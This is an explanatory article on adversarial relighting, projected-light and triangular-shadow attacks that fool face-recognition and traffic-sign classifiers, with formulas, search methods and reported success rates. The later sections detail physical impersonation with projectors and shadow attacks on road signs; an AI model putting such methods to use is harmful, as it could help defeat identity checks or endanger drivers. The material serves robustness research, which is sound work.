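# Adversarial relighting and shadow attacks on image recognition, and whether training against them helps under natural changes of light

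## What does light do to an image, and when is a lighting change adversarial?

Adversarial relighting changes the light in a picture, but not the objects in it, to make an image-recognition system fail. The change may alter the light's direction, dim it, tint it or add a shadow, so that a system that had recognised a face or road sign now gives a wrong answer. The altered pictures are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed on purpose to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers use them to test image classifiers (neural networks that assign a label to a picture) and train classifiers on them to make the classifiers harder to fool. Most studies do not measure whether this training also helps under light that no attacker chose, such as ordinary light in streets, in rooms or at night.

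### How a pixel gets its brightness

The usual starting point is a model of matte surfaces that goes back to Johann Heinrich Lambert, who described perfectly diffuse reflection in 1760. A matte surface scatters light evenly, so it looks equally bright from every viewing angle. What matters is how squarely it faces the lamp, because a beam that strikes a tilted surface spreads over a larger area and each point receives less of it. The light received falls with the cosine of the angle between the surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface) and the direction to the light:

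$$I = \rho \; e_d\,(\vec n \cdot \vec l)$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of the pixel, $\rho$ is the albedo (the share of incoming light that the surface reflects), $e_d$ is the strength of the lamp, and $\vec n \cdot \vec l$ is the cosine. Everything to the right of $\rho$ is the shading, the light that the point receives given its orientation.

A lamp of strength 1 lights a grey wall with an albedo of 0.6. When the wall faces the lamp, the cosine is 1 and the pixel has brightness 0.6. If the wall is tilted by 60 degrees, the cosine drops to 0.5, so the wall gets half the light and the pixel's brightness falls to 0.3, even though the paint hasn't changed.

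Real scenes also have light that arrives from all around, off the sky and off other surfaces. Baslamisli, Das and colleagues (2019), in *ShadingNet*, a neural network that separates surface colour from illumination, add this ambient light as a second term, $\rho\,e_a$. For a cast shadow, a dark region where another object blocks the light source, they remove the direct term entirely and a fraction $\alpha$ of the ambient light as well, which leaves $\rho\,e_a(1-\alpha)$. With an ambient strength of 0.2, the wall from the example looks like this:

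| Condition | Calculation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Wall faces the lamp | 0.6 × (1 + 0.2) | 0.72 |
| Wall tilts 60 degrees away | 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.2) | 0.42 |
| Cast shadow, a quarter of the ambient light blocked too | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Wall faces the lamp, camera exposure halved | 0.5 × 0.72 | 0.36 |

People use the word "shadow" for two of these effects, and the difference matters for attacks. The dark side of a nose is an attached shadow, which is shading on the object itself. The skin turns away from the lamp until the cosine reaches zero, so the darkness follows the shape of the face. The shadow of a branch on a stop sign is a cast shadow, and its outline depends on the branch, so it can run anywhere across the sign. A cast shadow has a core, the umbra, where the object blocks the whole light source, and usually a softer rim, the penumbra, where it blocks only part.

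A shorter camera exposure scales every pixel by the same factor, so the ratio between two pixels stays the same as long as bright areas don't saturate the sensor and dark areas aren't lost in noise. Moving the lamp changes those ratios. Changing the light's colour scales pixel values as changing its strength does, but with a separate factor for red, green and blue, so Baslamisli and colleagues include the light's colour in the shading rather than the albedo.

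A photograph records only the product of albedo and shading, and many pairs of the two give the same picture. The tilted wall in the table has brightness 0.42, but so would a darker wall with an albedo of 0.35 that faces the lamp (0.35 × 1.2), and a single pixel is not enough to tell them apart. An attacker who wants to relight a photo therefore has to estimate both factors first, usually with some assumption about what surfaces look like. A popular one, from Edwin Land and John McCann's Retinex algorithm of 1971, is that sharp jumps in brightness come from the surface and gentle changes from the light. Cast shadows with hard edges break that rule, and Baslamisli and colleagues gave this as their reason for modelling them separately.

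### Why a small pixel bound does not describe light

Much of the research on adversarial examples lets the attacker add a small number to each pixel, independently, up to a fixed limit. The limit is meant to keep the change too small to see, which ensures that the correct label stays the same. Lighting changes also preserve the label, but they can be plainly visible. In the table, a cast shadow takes the wall from 0.72 to 0.09. If the camera responds linearly, that is a drop of about 160 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, while a typical attack can change each pixel by only a handful. Anyone looking at the picture still sees a wall, now with a shadow on it.

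People manage this because light changes pixels together, in a pattern set by the shape of the scene. Noise of the same size that changed each pixel separately would obscure the picture. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) compares the two at a largest pixel change of about 0.82, where 1 is presumably the full range. The relit objects still look natural, but the versions changed pixel by pixel do not. No limit on pixel change therefore works well, because one wide enough to allow a hard shadow also allows images ruined by noise, while a tight one excludes nearly every change of light that a person would notice. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) makes the same point about weather and background colour.

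A change of lighting can alter a picture of a face more than a change of person does. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, photographed 25 men under tightly controlled conditions, with the lamp on the left and then on the right. They tested whether two pictures of one man under different lamps were closer to each other than pictures of two different men under the same lamp. With raw pixel values they were not, for any of the 25 faces, and each face could be confused with every other face in the set. They then tried 107 ways of processing the image that engineers considered fairly insensitive to light, such as edge maps and oriented filters, and the best still missed 20 per cent of the faces. (Moses et al., in the earlier conference paper *Face Recognition* (1994), reported that the better methods missed up to 30 per cent.) People who had learned the faces identified them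 in new pictures more than 97 per cent of the time.

That study shows that moving a lamp from left to right can change the pixels of a face image more than changing the person does, though it had no attacker and compared images by simple distances that nobody would use for recognition now. Adini and colleagues also cite a theoretical result of Moses and Ullman that, for unrestricted three-dimensional objects, no function of the image is invariant to illumination (except, presumably, trivial functions that also ignore the object). A recogniser therefore needs knowledge about the kind of object it recognises, such as faces or signs, and a neural network gets that knowledge from its training pictures.

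### The lighting set and three ways to score a model

If a pixel limit is unsuitable for lighting changes, the attacker needs a different limit. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a perturbation set $S(x)$, which contains all the images that one would treat as equivalent to the image $x$. For light, the corresponding lighting set contains all the lighting changes that an attacker or a training procedure may use on an image. Somebody has to choose which changes to include. For example, the set might let a lamp move anywhere in the half-sphere in front of a face and vary between half and double its original strength. It must exclude total darkness, because a person couldn't name the object either. When nobody can write the limits as a formula, Wong and Kolter learn the set from pairs of photographs of the same scene. A generator network turns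 an image and a short list of numbers into an altered image, and the set contains everything the network produces while those numbers stay within a given radius.

A lighting change is adversarial when someone picks it from a set of possible changes because it makes the model fail. A natural illumination shift is a difference in lighting between training and use that nobody chose in order to do harm. An adversarial image can look ordinary, and the same dim frame could be either kind, depending on whether a search found it or a passing cloud caused it.

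Scoring needs a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Write $f_w$ for a model with weights $w$, $R(x,u)$ for image $x$ after lighting change $u$, and $\mathcal U(x)$ for the lighting set. Then one can ask for

- the average loss over photographs as natural light made them, $\mathbb E\,\ell(f_w(x),y)$;
- the average loss when $u$ comes at random from the set;
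- the average, over images, of the loss under the worst $u$ in the set.

The last two can differ enormously. Suppose a model fails only when the lamp stands within a 5-degree band out of 180. Random draws land there one time in 36, so the random average hardly moves, while the worst-case score counts the image as a failure. Training on random draws is random lighting augmentation. Worst-case lighting training aims at the third score and solves

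$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{u\,\in\,\mathcal U(x)} \ell\big(f_w(R(x,u)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

This is the standard adversarial training formula, with relighting in place of added noise. Robey and colleagues describe it as two coupled problems. In the inner problem, the trainer holds the model fixed and searches for the lighting change that raises the loss most on each training picture. In the outer problem, the trainer holds those relit pictures fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model labels them correctly. The search then repeats, because the worst lighting for the old weights is probably no longer the worst for the new ones. If the only allowed lighting change is no change at all, this reduces to ordinary training. In practice, the inner search takes only a few steps of approximate optimisation, so the model trains on lighting that is bad but not provably the worst.

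Worst-case and random training also place different requirements on the lighting set, which Wong and Kolter formalize. For worst-case training, the set must contain something close to each real change in light. For random training, it must also give those changes a high probability. A set that includes dusk but produces it once in a million draws would work for worst-case training but be useless for random training.

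### From darker road frames to rendered light

The first searches for harmful light tried only very crude lighting changes. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a tool for testing neural networks, searched for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagreed, so no person had to supply the right answer. Its lighting search raised or lowered all pixel values by the same amount. In one case, Nvidia's DAVE-2 driving network correctly steered left on a road frame but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. From 2,000 starting frames, the tool found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of three driving networks. These counts are not error rates, because a disagreement does not show which network is wrong.

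*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) replaced the panel of networks with the rule that a car should steer about the same way whatever the light. It changed brightness by adding a constant to each pixel and contrast by multiplying each pixel by a constant. It also tested rotation, blur, fog and rain, and found thousands of violations across three leading models from a public self-driving competition. That count covers all these changes, not light alone. Under the Lambertian formula, multiplying is a fair stand-in for a change in exposure. Adding a constant is not really a change of light, since it brightens a black tyre as much as a white lane marking, and the result looks more like haze. Neither operation can simulate a change in the sun's position. Later driving tests aimed for more realistic weather. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), *DeepRoad* used a generative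 network to produce snowy and rainy scenes that simple filters could not imitate.

The other line of work placed a renderer, a program that computes a picture from a three-dimensional scene, before the classifier so that the attacker could search over different lighting. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used this approach on objects from 55 categories, changing surface orientation, illumination or material. Attacks on illumination alone succeeded on 29.61 per cent of images against AlexNet, an 8-layer network, and on 14.16 per cent against a 34-layer network. Attacks that changed pixels freely succeeded on practically all images.

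I would not read those numbers as reassurance about light, though, and neither should the

 reader, because Zeng and colleagues also capped the change in each pixel at 18 levels out of 255 and cut off anything beyond that. A lamp that moves changes thousands of pixels at once, many of them by far more than 18 levels, so the cap removed most of what light can do. The comparison with free pixel changes is still instructive. Zeng and colleagues observe that altering each pixel on its own amounts to repainting the surface point by point, a change of albedo, and when they tried to reproduce such pixel attacks by adjusting light, shape and material, they almost never could.

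Liu and colleagues removed the pixel cap and limited the light instead. They described the light arriving from all directions with 49 numbers per colour channel, the coefficients of spherical harmonics (smooth patterns on a sphere). Their renderer calculates how each pixel changes with each of those numbers. Combining this with the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to each pixel gives the direction in which to change the light to fool the classifier. The attack usually took fewer than ten such steps and a few seconds of computing. Under one such light, a 101-layer network labelled a T-shirt a miniskirt, with 28 per cent confidence against 21 for T-shirt. A light optimised on five camera views of an object also fooled the network on 64.2 per cent of views not used in the optimisation.

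They then restricted the search to a daylight model with only three adjustable parameters. Harmful skies still existed but were harder to find. An attack's success therefore depends in large part on the size of the set of lighting conditions it can search, so success rates from different sets can't be compared.

### Resisting the attack and working in real light

Three measures recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test images. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong. Robust accuracy is accuracy when each test image carries the worst lighting change that the attack could find. The last two add up to 100 per cent only if the attack is run on every test image. Many attackers skip images that the model already gets wrong, in which case robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. For example,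 if clean accuracy is 90 per cent and the attack succeeds on 40 per cent of the correctly labelled images, robust accuracy is 54 per cent. A weak search overstates robust accuracy because it misses lighting changes that would have caused errors.

All three can improve without showing how the model performs in lighting that was missing from its training images. Clean test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and share their mix of lighting, so measuring this takes real photographs from other conditions. Tian and colleagues list a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. No optimizer chose that lighting, and an engineer could not tell from robust accuracy on relit images alone whether the next system would handle it.

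Liu and colleagues tested on photographs, which was unusual at the time. They trained one type of network on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes, either unchanged, with 100 added images under random light, or with 100 added images under adversarial light. They then took 500 photographs of oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. Average accuracy on these photographs over five trained networks was 4.6 per cent with plain training, 40.4 per cent with random light and 65.8 per cent with adversarial light. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was about 77 per cent in all three cases.

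The 25-point gap between random and adversarial light is interesting because both versions had the same number of extra images and differed only in the search. But the test contains only one kind of object, so a network that had simply become more likely to answer "orange" would also score higher. A score of 77 per cent on a hundred classes is too coarse a check to rule that out. The light also came from a projector covering a fixed range of directions, which is very different from the light on a street at dusk. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

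## How do relighting attacks make face recognition fail?

The rendered-light attack in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* worked on computer models of objects, so the attackers already had each object's shape. Someone attacking a face recogniser usually has only a photograph. In *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) estimate the shape and the light from that photograph, then search for a new light under which the recogniser no longer matches the face to the right person.

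A face recogniser is a neural network that turns each photo into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photos together and pushes those of different people apart. To compare photos with embeddings $a$ and $b$, the system computes their cosine similarity, $a\cdot b\,/\,(\|a\|\|b\|)$, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system treats the photos as showing the same person. An attacker can dodge, by lowering the similarity to the person's own photos, or impersonate, by raising the similarity to somebody else's. Zhang and colleagues study dodging.

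### Relighting without knowing the skin colour

Zhang and colleagues write the Lambertian model as $I = R \odot f(N,L)$, where $R$ is the albedo, $N$ the surface normals, $L$ the light and $f$ the shading function, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a new light $\hat L$ they divide out the old shading and multiply in the new:

$$\hat I = \frac{f(N,\hat L)}{f(N,L)}\odot I$$

The albedo cancels, which gives albedo-quotient relighting its name. The tilted wall from the previous section had brightness 0.42 under a shading of 0.7. To show it facing the lamp, where the shading is 1.2, we multiply 0.42 by 1.2/0.7 and get the correct brightness of 0.72, without using the albedo of 0.6.

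The ambiguity between surface and light remains, though, in the estimates of $N$ and $L$, which Zhang and colleagues take from existing tools for portrait relighting and for fitting a three-dimensional face to a photo. The shading function has no term for cast shadows, so if the nose already casts a shadow on the cheek in the original photo, the method treats the shadow as dark skin and leaves it in place when the light moves.

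### Why nine numbers nearly suffice

The light $L$ is a list of nine numbers, the coefficients of the first nine spherical harmonics, the same smooth patterns that *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* used in larger number. Up to constant factors, the shading of a point with normal $(n_x,n_y,n_z)$ is

$$L_1 + L_2 n_y + L_3 n_z + L_4 n_x + L_5 n_x n_y + L_6 n_y n_z + L_7(3n_z^2-1) + L_8 n_x n_z + L_9(n_x^2-n_y^2)$$

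The first term describes equal light from every direction. The next three make one side brighter than the other, and the last five describe patterns such as light from both sides with darkness between.

Such a short list works because matte skin blurs the light that falls on it. Each point collects light from the whole half-sphere in front of it, weighted by the cosine of the light's angle to the surface normal, and this averaging removes fine detail in the surroundings. If we group patterns of light from coarsest to finest, the averaging multiplies the uniform pattern by 1 and the next four groups by 2/3, 1/4, 0 and −1/24. These five groups contain 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 patterns, so almost everything that reaches the eye comes from the nine patterns in the first three groups.

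*An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps* (Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan, 2001) approximates the lighting on matte surfaces with nine numbers, with an average error of about 1 per cent. It assumes distant light, no shadows and no light bouncing between surfaces. According to *Nine Points of Light*, Ronen Basri and David Jacobs showed that nine basis images, added in different proportions, closely approximate every image of a convex matte object under any lighting.

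A face isn't convex, however, so the nose casts a shadow on the cheek and the brow on the eyes. These cast shadows can have sharp edges that no mixture of smooth patterns reproduces. *Nine Points of Light* reports that cast shadows only somewhat increase the number of dimensions real faces need, so the loss from ignoring them is moderate. The nine numbers also leave out highlights on oily skin or glasses, and lamps so close that the forehead gets much more light than the chin. Zhang and colleagues use the same nine numbers for every colour channel, so their light cannot change colour either.

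The few remaining lighting coefficients can change pixels a lot. If $L_1 = 1$ and all the others are 0, light falls evenly on the face. Raising $L_4$ to 0.4 changes the shading to 1.24 on a cheek with $n_x = 0.6$ and to 0.76 on the opposite cheek, where $n_x = -0.6$. Two patches of skin that both had brightness 0.5 now have 0.62 and 0.38, a shift of about 31 levels out of 255 in each.

### The search, and a network that skips it

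The attacker looks for the light that makes the relit photo least similar to the original:

$$\hat L = \arg\min_{L'}\ \mathrm{sim}\Big(\phi\Big(\tfrac{f(N,L')}{f(N,L)}\odot I\Big),\ \phi(I)\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|L'-L\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\phi$ is the recogniser and sim is cosine similarity. The condition limits the change in each of the nine coefficients to at most $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues start from the estimated light and pass derivatives back through the recogniser and the quotient to find whether raising or lowering each coefficient reduces the similarity. They then move each coefficient by a fixed amount in the direction that reduces similarity, and repeat both steps until they have made ten moves. With $\epsilon = 0.4$ each move is 0.04, so a coefficient reaches its limit only if it moves the same way every time.

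They also trained a network, ARNet, to replace the ten steps with a single pass. Its first part estimates the original light from the photo, a small middle part turns that light into a harmful one, and the last part redraws the face under the new light. They first trained the outer two parts as an ordinary relighting tool, then froze them and trained only the middle part, with a loss that adds the similarity to the average pixel change. In the "dynamic" version, some weights of the middle part depend on the face in the picture. The penalty on pixel change limits the attack more loosely than a fixed $\epsilon$ would. The iterative search tended to settle on light from one direction, while ARNet produced more complicated patterns that no single lamp would give.

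### Random light against chosen light

For the test, Zhang and colleagues took sixteen photos of each person, kept eight as references and relit the other eight. They compared every relit photo with every reference photo of every person. The photos came from the test sets of two public collections, CelebA (19,962 images of 1,000 people) and VGGFace2 (169,000 images of 500 people).

They scored the recogniser with the AUC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts against the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A lower AUC means a stronger attack. The comparison condition changed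 each of the nine coefficients by a random amount within the same $\epsilon$. FaceNet, an influential recogniser from 2015, scored 0.9965 on the original CelebA photos and 0.9736 on VGGFace2. Under altered light the scores were:

| $\epsilon$ | CelebA, random light | CelebA, chosen light | VGGFace2, random light | VGGFace2, chosen light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9962 | 0.9946 | 0.9727 | 0.9687 |
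| 0.2 | 0.9953 | 0.9841 | 0.9709 | 0.9533 |
| 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.8952 | 0.9634 | 0.8339 |
| 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.7245 | 0.9116 | 0.6789 |

On CelebA, random relighting at $\epsilon = 0.4$ only raises the share of comparisons in which FaceNet scores a stranger's photo above the right person's from 0.35 to 0.7 per cent. When an attacker chooses the light, the share rises to about 10 per cent at the same $\epsilon$, and to more than a quarter at $\epsilon = 0.8$. Testing FaceNet only with random relighting at 0.4 would therefore probably miss this weakness.

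Comparing random and chosen light at equal $\epsilon$ somewhat overstates the benefit of the search, because part of the gap comes from the size of the change. Random draws land anywhere between the limits, so a typical random change is only about 58 per cent as large as the limit, while repeated steps in one direction tend to end at the limit. The table allows a fairer comparison, between random light at $\epsilon = 0.8$ and chosen light at $\epsilon = 0.4$. The typical random change is then about 0.46 per coefficient, which is more than the chosen light can reach, but the random light still does less damage (0.9506 against 0.8952), so the direction of the change matters a good deal as well as its size.

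A second worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that Zhang and colleagues describe the random baseline in two ways, once as relit with the quotient formula and once with DPR (deep portrait relighting), a neural network that redraws portraits under a given light. If they used DPR, the random and chosen conditions differ in the renderer as well as in the light. Their automatic measures of image quality partly address this. On BRISQUE, a score that rises as a picture looks less natural, the CelebA originals average 33.5, random light at 0.8 gives 38.1 and chosen light at 0.4 gives 39.9. Pictures of roughly equal quality therefore produce quite different AUCs, though the chosen ones are slightly worse. The team reports no test with human viewers, so it isn't clear how many of the chosen-light faces at $\epsilon = 0.8$, where BRISQUE reaches 44.7, a person would still recognise.

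ARNet was weaker against FaceNet than the full search at 0.4. The AUC for the dynamic version was 0.963 on CelebA and 0.916 on VGGFace2. ARNet's pictures scored better on quality (36.9 against 39.9 on CelebA, where lower is better).

### Other recognisers, and the direction of the harmful light

An attack computed on one recogniser may or may not work on another. Zhang and colleagues fed the photos that they had relit to fool FaceNet to two later systems, ArcFace and CosFace, which had played no part in the search. These are the CelebA results:

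| Recogniser | Original | Random, 0.4 | Chosen, 0.4 | Chosen, 0.8 | One-step network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (attacked) | 0.9965 | 0.9928 | 0.8952 | 0.7245 | 0.9633 |
| ArcFace | 0.9459 | 0.9258 | 0.8394 | 0.7300 | 0.8527 |
| CosFace | 0.9613 | 0.9424 | 0.8486 | 0.7328 | 0.8668 |

At 0.4, the two systems the attacker didn't use lose around 0.11 each, compared with 0.10 for FaceNet. With the one-step network, which learned to fool FaceNet, they lose nearly three times as much as FaceNet does. By contrast, adversarial noise on individual pixels is usually much less effective against models other than the one it was made for.

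One explanation is that nine numbers are too few to exploit the quirks of a particular network, so the search can only find light that obscures what every recogniser relies on. Another is that ArcFace and CosFace, at least in the versions tested, handle relit photos less well. The random column supports this second explanation, since both lose about 0.02 there and FaceNet loses less than 0.004. Both explanations could be true. If the first is the main one, a defender has some reason for optimism, because light that impairs all recognisers is more likely to resemble light that impairs them in ordinary use. The results in these tables don't test that.

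To see where the harmful light comes from, Zhang and colleagues drew the old and the new light on a sphere, marked the spot where they differed most, and counted the spots over many faces. When the limit $\epsilon$ is 0.1 or 0.2, the spots cluster at four positions around the centre, and relighting faces from those positions lowered the similarity more than relighting them from elsewhere. As the limit grows, the spots spread, and at 0.4 and 0.8 they gather towards the bottom. This may be because sun, sky and ceiling lamps all shine from above, so training photos contain few faces lit from below, but this is a guess, since the team didn't count the lighting directions in those photos. The spots also show only the size of the difference, so a spot near the chin could mean either added light or lost light there.

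### One volunteer and a bulb on a robotic arm

A light computed for a photo might not exist in any real room, so Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce one. They photographed a volunteer under natural light with a fixed camera and ran the search on that photo. Then they mounted a bulb on a robotic arm and moved it in small steps, estimating the nine coefficients from each new camera frame and comparing them with the target. To guide the bulb, they drew a sphere under the current light and another under the target light. The position of the brightest point showed which way to move the bulb, and the size of the bright patch gave the distance. When the two lights matched, they took a new photo.

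The FaceNet similarity to a reference photo of the volunteer was 0.7099 for the original photo, 0.3107 for the computed one and 0.5896 under the real bulb. The drop under the real bulb was therefore about 30 per cent of the computed drop. Random relighting changed the similarity only slightly.

Some shortfall is unsurprising, because a single bulb cannot produce every pattern that nine free numbers can describe. Some of those patterns include negative light, which no lamp can produce, and the limit on $\epsilon$ does not exclude them. In the two-coefficient example above, a limit of 0.8 allows $L_1 = 0.2$ and $L_4 = 0.8$, which gives the far cheek a shading of −0.28.

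A test on one person can show that a real lamp placed at the computed position can lower a recogniser's score, but not how often this works, on whom, or in what rooms. Zhang and colleagues also do not appear to have taken repeated photos under unchanged light, which would show how much the score varies on its own. Whether the volunteer would have been locked out depends on the threshold. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, use 0.43 for FaceNet, the value that gives the highest accuracy on a standard test set. If that value suits the version of FaceNet that Zhang and colleagues ran, the computed photo fails the check and the real photo passes it.

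### Later attacks with light

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, used the same idea to protect photos from face swapping. Face-swapping software uses a recognition network to extract the identity of the person whose face it puts on someone else. Lyu and colleagues alter a person's photo before it goes online so that this extraction goes wrong. They search the nine lighting coefficients against eight face-recognition networks at once, with DPR as the renderer, and add pixel noise of at most 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1.

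Lyu and colleagues limit the lighting more carefully than a plain $\epsilon$ does. To avoid badly lit faces, they hold the first coefficient, which sets overall brightness, at 1 and the second at 0, and they penalize the other seven for leaving the range typical of the training photos. If the photos of Zhang and colleagues are on the same scale, their $\epsilon$ of 0.8 would let overall brightness fall from 1 to 0.2. Limits drawn from real photos keep the lighting closer to ordinary light, so they may be better to train with. Lyu and colleagues tested on five face-swapping systems and report stronger results than eight earlier methods, but their attack combines light and noise, so the results can't be credited to the light alone. *Lighting is Unreliable* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), by a different team that shares Qing Guo with the 2021 study, applied adversarial relighting to software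 that measures heart rate from face video, not to face recognition.

Other groups use a projector, an approach that began with *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020). This feasibility study used an off-the-shelf projector and camera, which an attacker calibrates once for a given room and then uses against many enrolled people. Projection barely resembles relighting, because a lamp changes the whole face according to its shape, whereas a projector can send a different brightness to each small patch of skin. On camera, the result comes close to face paint, and the attacker can choose from far more lighting patterns than nine numbers can describe.

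Jiang and colleagues give the clearest numbers for projection attacks, which they used for impersonation. They filmed each attacker briefly, picked five views, and computed one grey pattern that would make all five resemble a chosen target. A cheap projector blurs fine detail, distorts brightness and adds interference stripes, so they accounted for those flaws when computing the pattern. For instance, they pushed neighbouring pixels towards equal values, in blocks large enough for the projector to show. They tested the attack in an office with fixed lighting, using five real people and five dummy heads or masks as attackers.

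For the real people, when the search and the test used the same recogniser, ArcFace's similarity to the target was 0.77 in the computer and 0.67 in the photograph, against a threshold of 0.28. FaceNet's was 0.88 and 0.68, against a threshold of 0.43. The weakest transfer, from FaceNet to a smaller network called MobileFace, averaged 0.31 against a threshold of 0.21. Jiang and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100 per cent, counting the best of three photos for each attacker. Three commercial systems, Face++, Baidu and Tencent, gave average confidence scores of 70.2, 80.7 and 45.8 per cent that attacker and target were the same person. There are no scores for the same faces with the projector off, so it's hard to say how much of that confidence the projector caused.

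The projected pattern also has to compete with other light, so a fixed office light is the easy case. *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore models projected and natural light together. According to the *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025), the model combines the projector's spectrum, the spectrum of sunlight, the colours that skin reflects, and a network that imitates the camera's processing. The skin curve is for Asian skin only, so the colours would presumably need to be recalculated for other people. The pattern contains eyes, eyebrows and a nose, which the attacker lines up with the real ones. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide identity in face images, describes an attack called Agile that is even less like relighting. It sends an infrared laser into the camera's sensor, so the light on the face doesn't change.

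Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, held printed portraits up to the camera and shone simple coloured light on them. This attack mostly works by defeating the anti-spoofing stage, which checks whether a live person is present. It fooled that stage more than 96 per cent of the time and the whole system 88 per cent of the time. The system fails here because it accepts a printed portrait as a live face, rather than because it can't recognise a real one.

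These studies contain little on defences. Cao and colleagues report that their attack gets past the common ones. Zhang and colleagues expect theirs to weaken on blurred or partly covered faces, but they tried no defence, and neither they nor Jiang and colleagues retrained a recogniser on the lighting they had found. Retraining would take fairly little computation with the one-step network, which needs a single pass per photo where the search needs ten rounds of derivatives, but Zhang and colleagues used the network only to attack.

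## How can a shadow make a traffic-sign recognizer misread a sign?

The relighting attacks on faces worked by changing the shading and did not model cast shadows. Shading is of little use against a traffic sign, because the sign is flat and a distant lamp lights all of it equally. Moving the lamp brightens or darkens the whole sign by one factor, much like a change in camera exposure, which is already common in ordinary photographs of signs. To change one part of the sign relative to another, an attacker has to block some of the light with a shadow or add more light.

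In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) block some of the light falling on a sign, looking for a triangular shadow that makes a neural network mislabel it. Few people pay attention to a shadow on a sign, whereas earlier physical attacks used stickers, which require access to the sign, or laser beams and projected patterns, which look out of place on a road.

### A triangle and a darkness factor

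To draw a shadow on a photo, Zhong and colleagues convert the photo from red, green and blue values to LAB, a colour space with one channel for lightness (L) and two for colour (A runs from green to red, B from blue to yellow). They multiply L by a factor $k$ at every pixel that lies both on the sign and inside the triangle, and leave everything else alone:

$$L'_{ij} = \begin{cases} k\,L_{ij} & \text{on the sign and inside the triangle}\\ L_{ij} & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

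To find a realistic $k$, they compared shaded and unshaded areas in 400 photographs of real shadows from the SBU Shadow collection. On average, shaded areas had 0.43 times the lightness of unshaded ones. The A channel hardly changed (0.99 times), and B fell to 0.90 times its unshaded value, a small difference that their rule ignores.

A $k$ of 0.43 means a darker shadow than it sounds, because L measures how light a surface looks rather than how much light comes off it. The standard definition is $L = 116\,(Y/Y_n)^{1/3} - 16$, where $Y/Y_n$ is the pixel's luminance as a share of white's. The grey wall from the earlier example had brightness 0.72 in the lamp's light and 0.09 in a cast shadow, which correspond to an L of about 88 and 36. The shadow removed seven-eighths of the light, but $k$ is 0.41, close to the average in the real photographs.

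### Searching without gradients

A triangle has three corners with two coordinates each, so the attacker searches over only six numbers. Zhong and colleagues assume a black-box setting, in which the attacker can submit images to the network and see its confidence in each label but knows nothing about its internal structure. Write $S(x,V,k)$ for photo $x$ with a shadow whose corners are $V$, and $f_y$ for the network's confidence in the true label $y$. The search is then

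$$\min_{V}\; f_y\big(S(x,V,k)\big)$$

and it stops as soon as the network's top label is wrong.

Attackers who can't see inside a recognizer often use zeroth-order optimisation. They change each corner coordinate of the shadow triangle slightly, measure how the recognizer's score changes, and follow the estimated slope. In this attack, the estimated slopes were either extremely large or close to zero. According to Zhong and colleagues, the likely reason is that corners sit on whole pixels and each pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it. A tiny change therefore has no effect, while a slightly larger one moves a batch of pixels into or out of the shadow at once.

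The attack searches for an effective shadow using particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on how flocks of birds look for food. The search starts with a set of random triangles. In each round, every triangle moves, with some momentum, towards the best one it has found so far and the best one the whole set has found, and the network scores the new positions. If a run fails, the search restarts with new random triangles, for up to five runs in all. Using five runs instead of one raised the success rate noticeably, but further restarts added little.

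A shadow computed for one still photo may stop working when the camera moves closer or the exposure changes. So for the tests on real signs, the search minimises the network's average confidence in the correct label over the photo and ten randomly altered copies, with lower resolution, different brightness, a tilted perspective, motion blur and a slightly different $k$. This averaging is called expectation over transformation, and most physical attacks use some form of it. Once the search has found a wrong label, a second search raises the network's confidence in that label. Without this step, the label might change from frame to frame, and a car could defend itself by taking a majority vote.

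### Results on two collections of sign photographs

Zhong and colleagues tested the attack on the 16 most common classes in LISA, a set of photographs of US signs, and on GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. They attacked LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, two small classifiers that many attack studies use, which correctly classified 99.63 and 99.00 per cent of unaltered test images, respectively. The second column of the table converts $k$ into the share of light that a bright white area (L = 90) would still reflect in the shadow.

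| $k$ | Light left | LISA success | GTSRB success | Mean queries, LISA | Mean queries, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3% | 100.00% | 97.37% | 27 | 98 |
| 0.43 | 14% | 98.23% | 90.47% | 91 | 127 |
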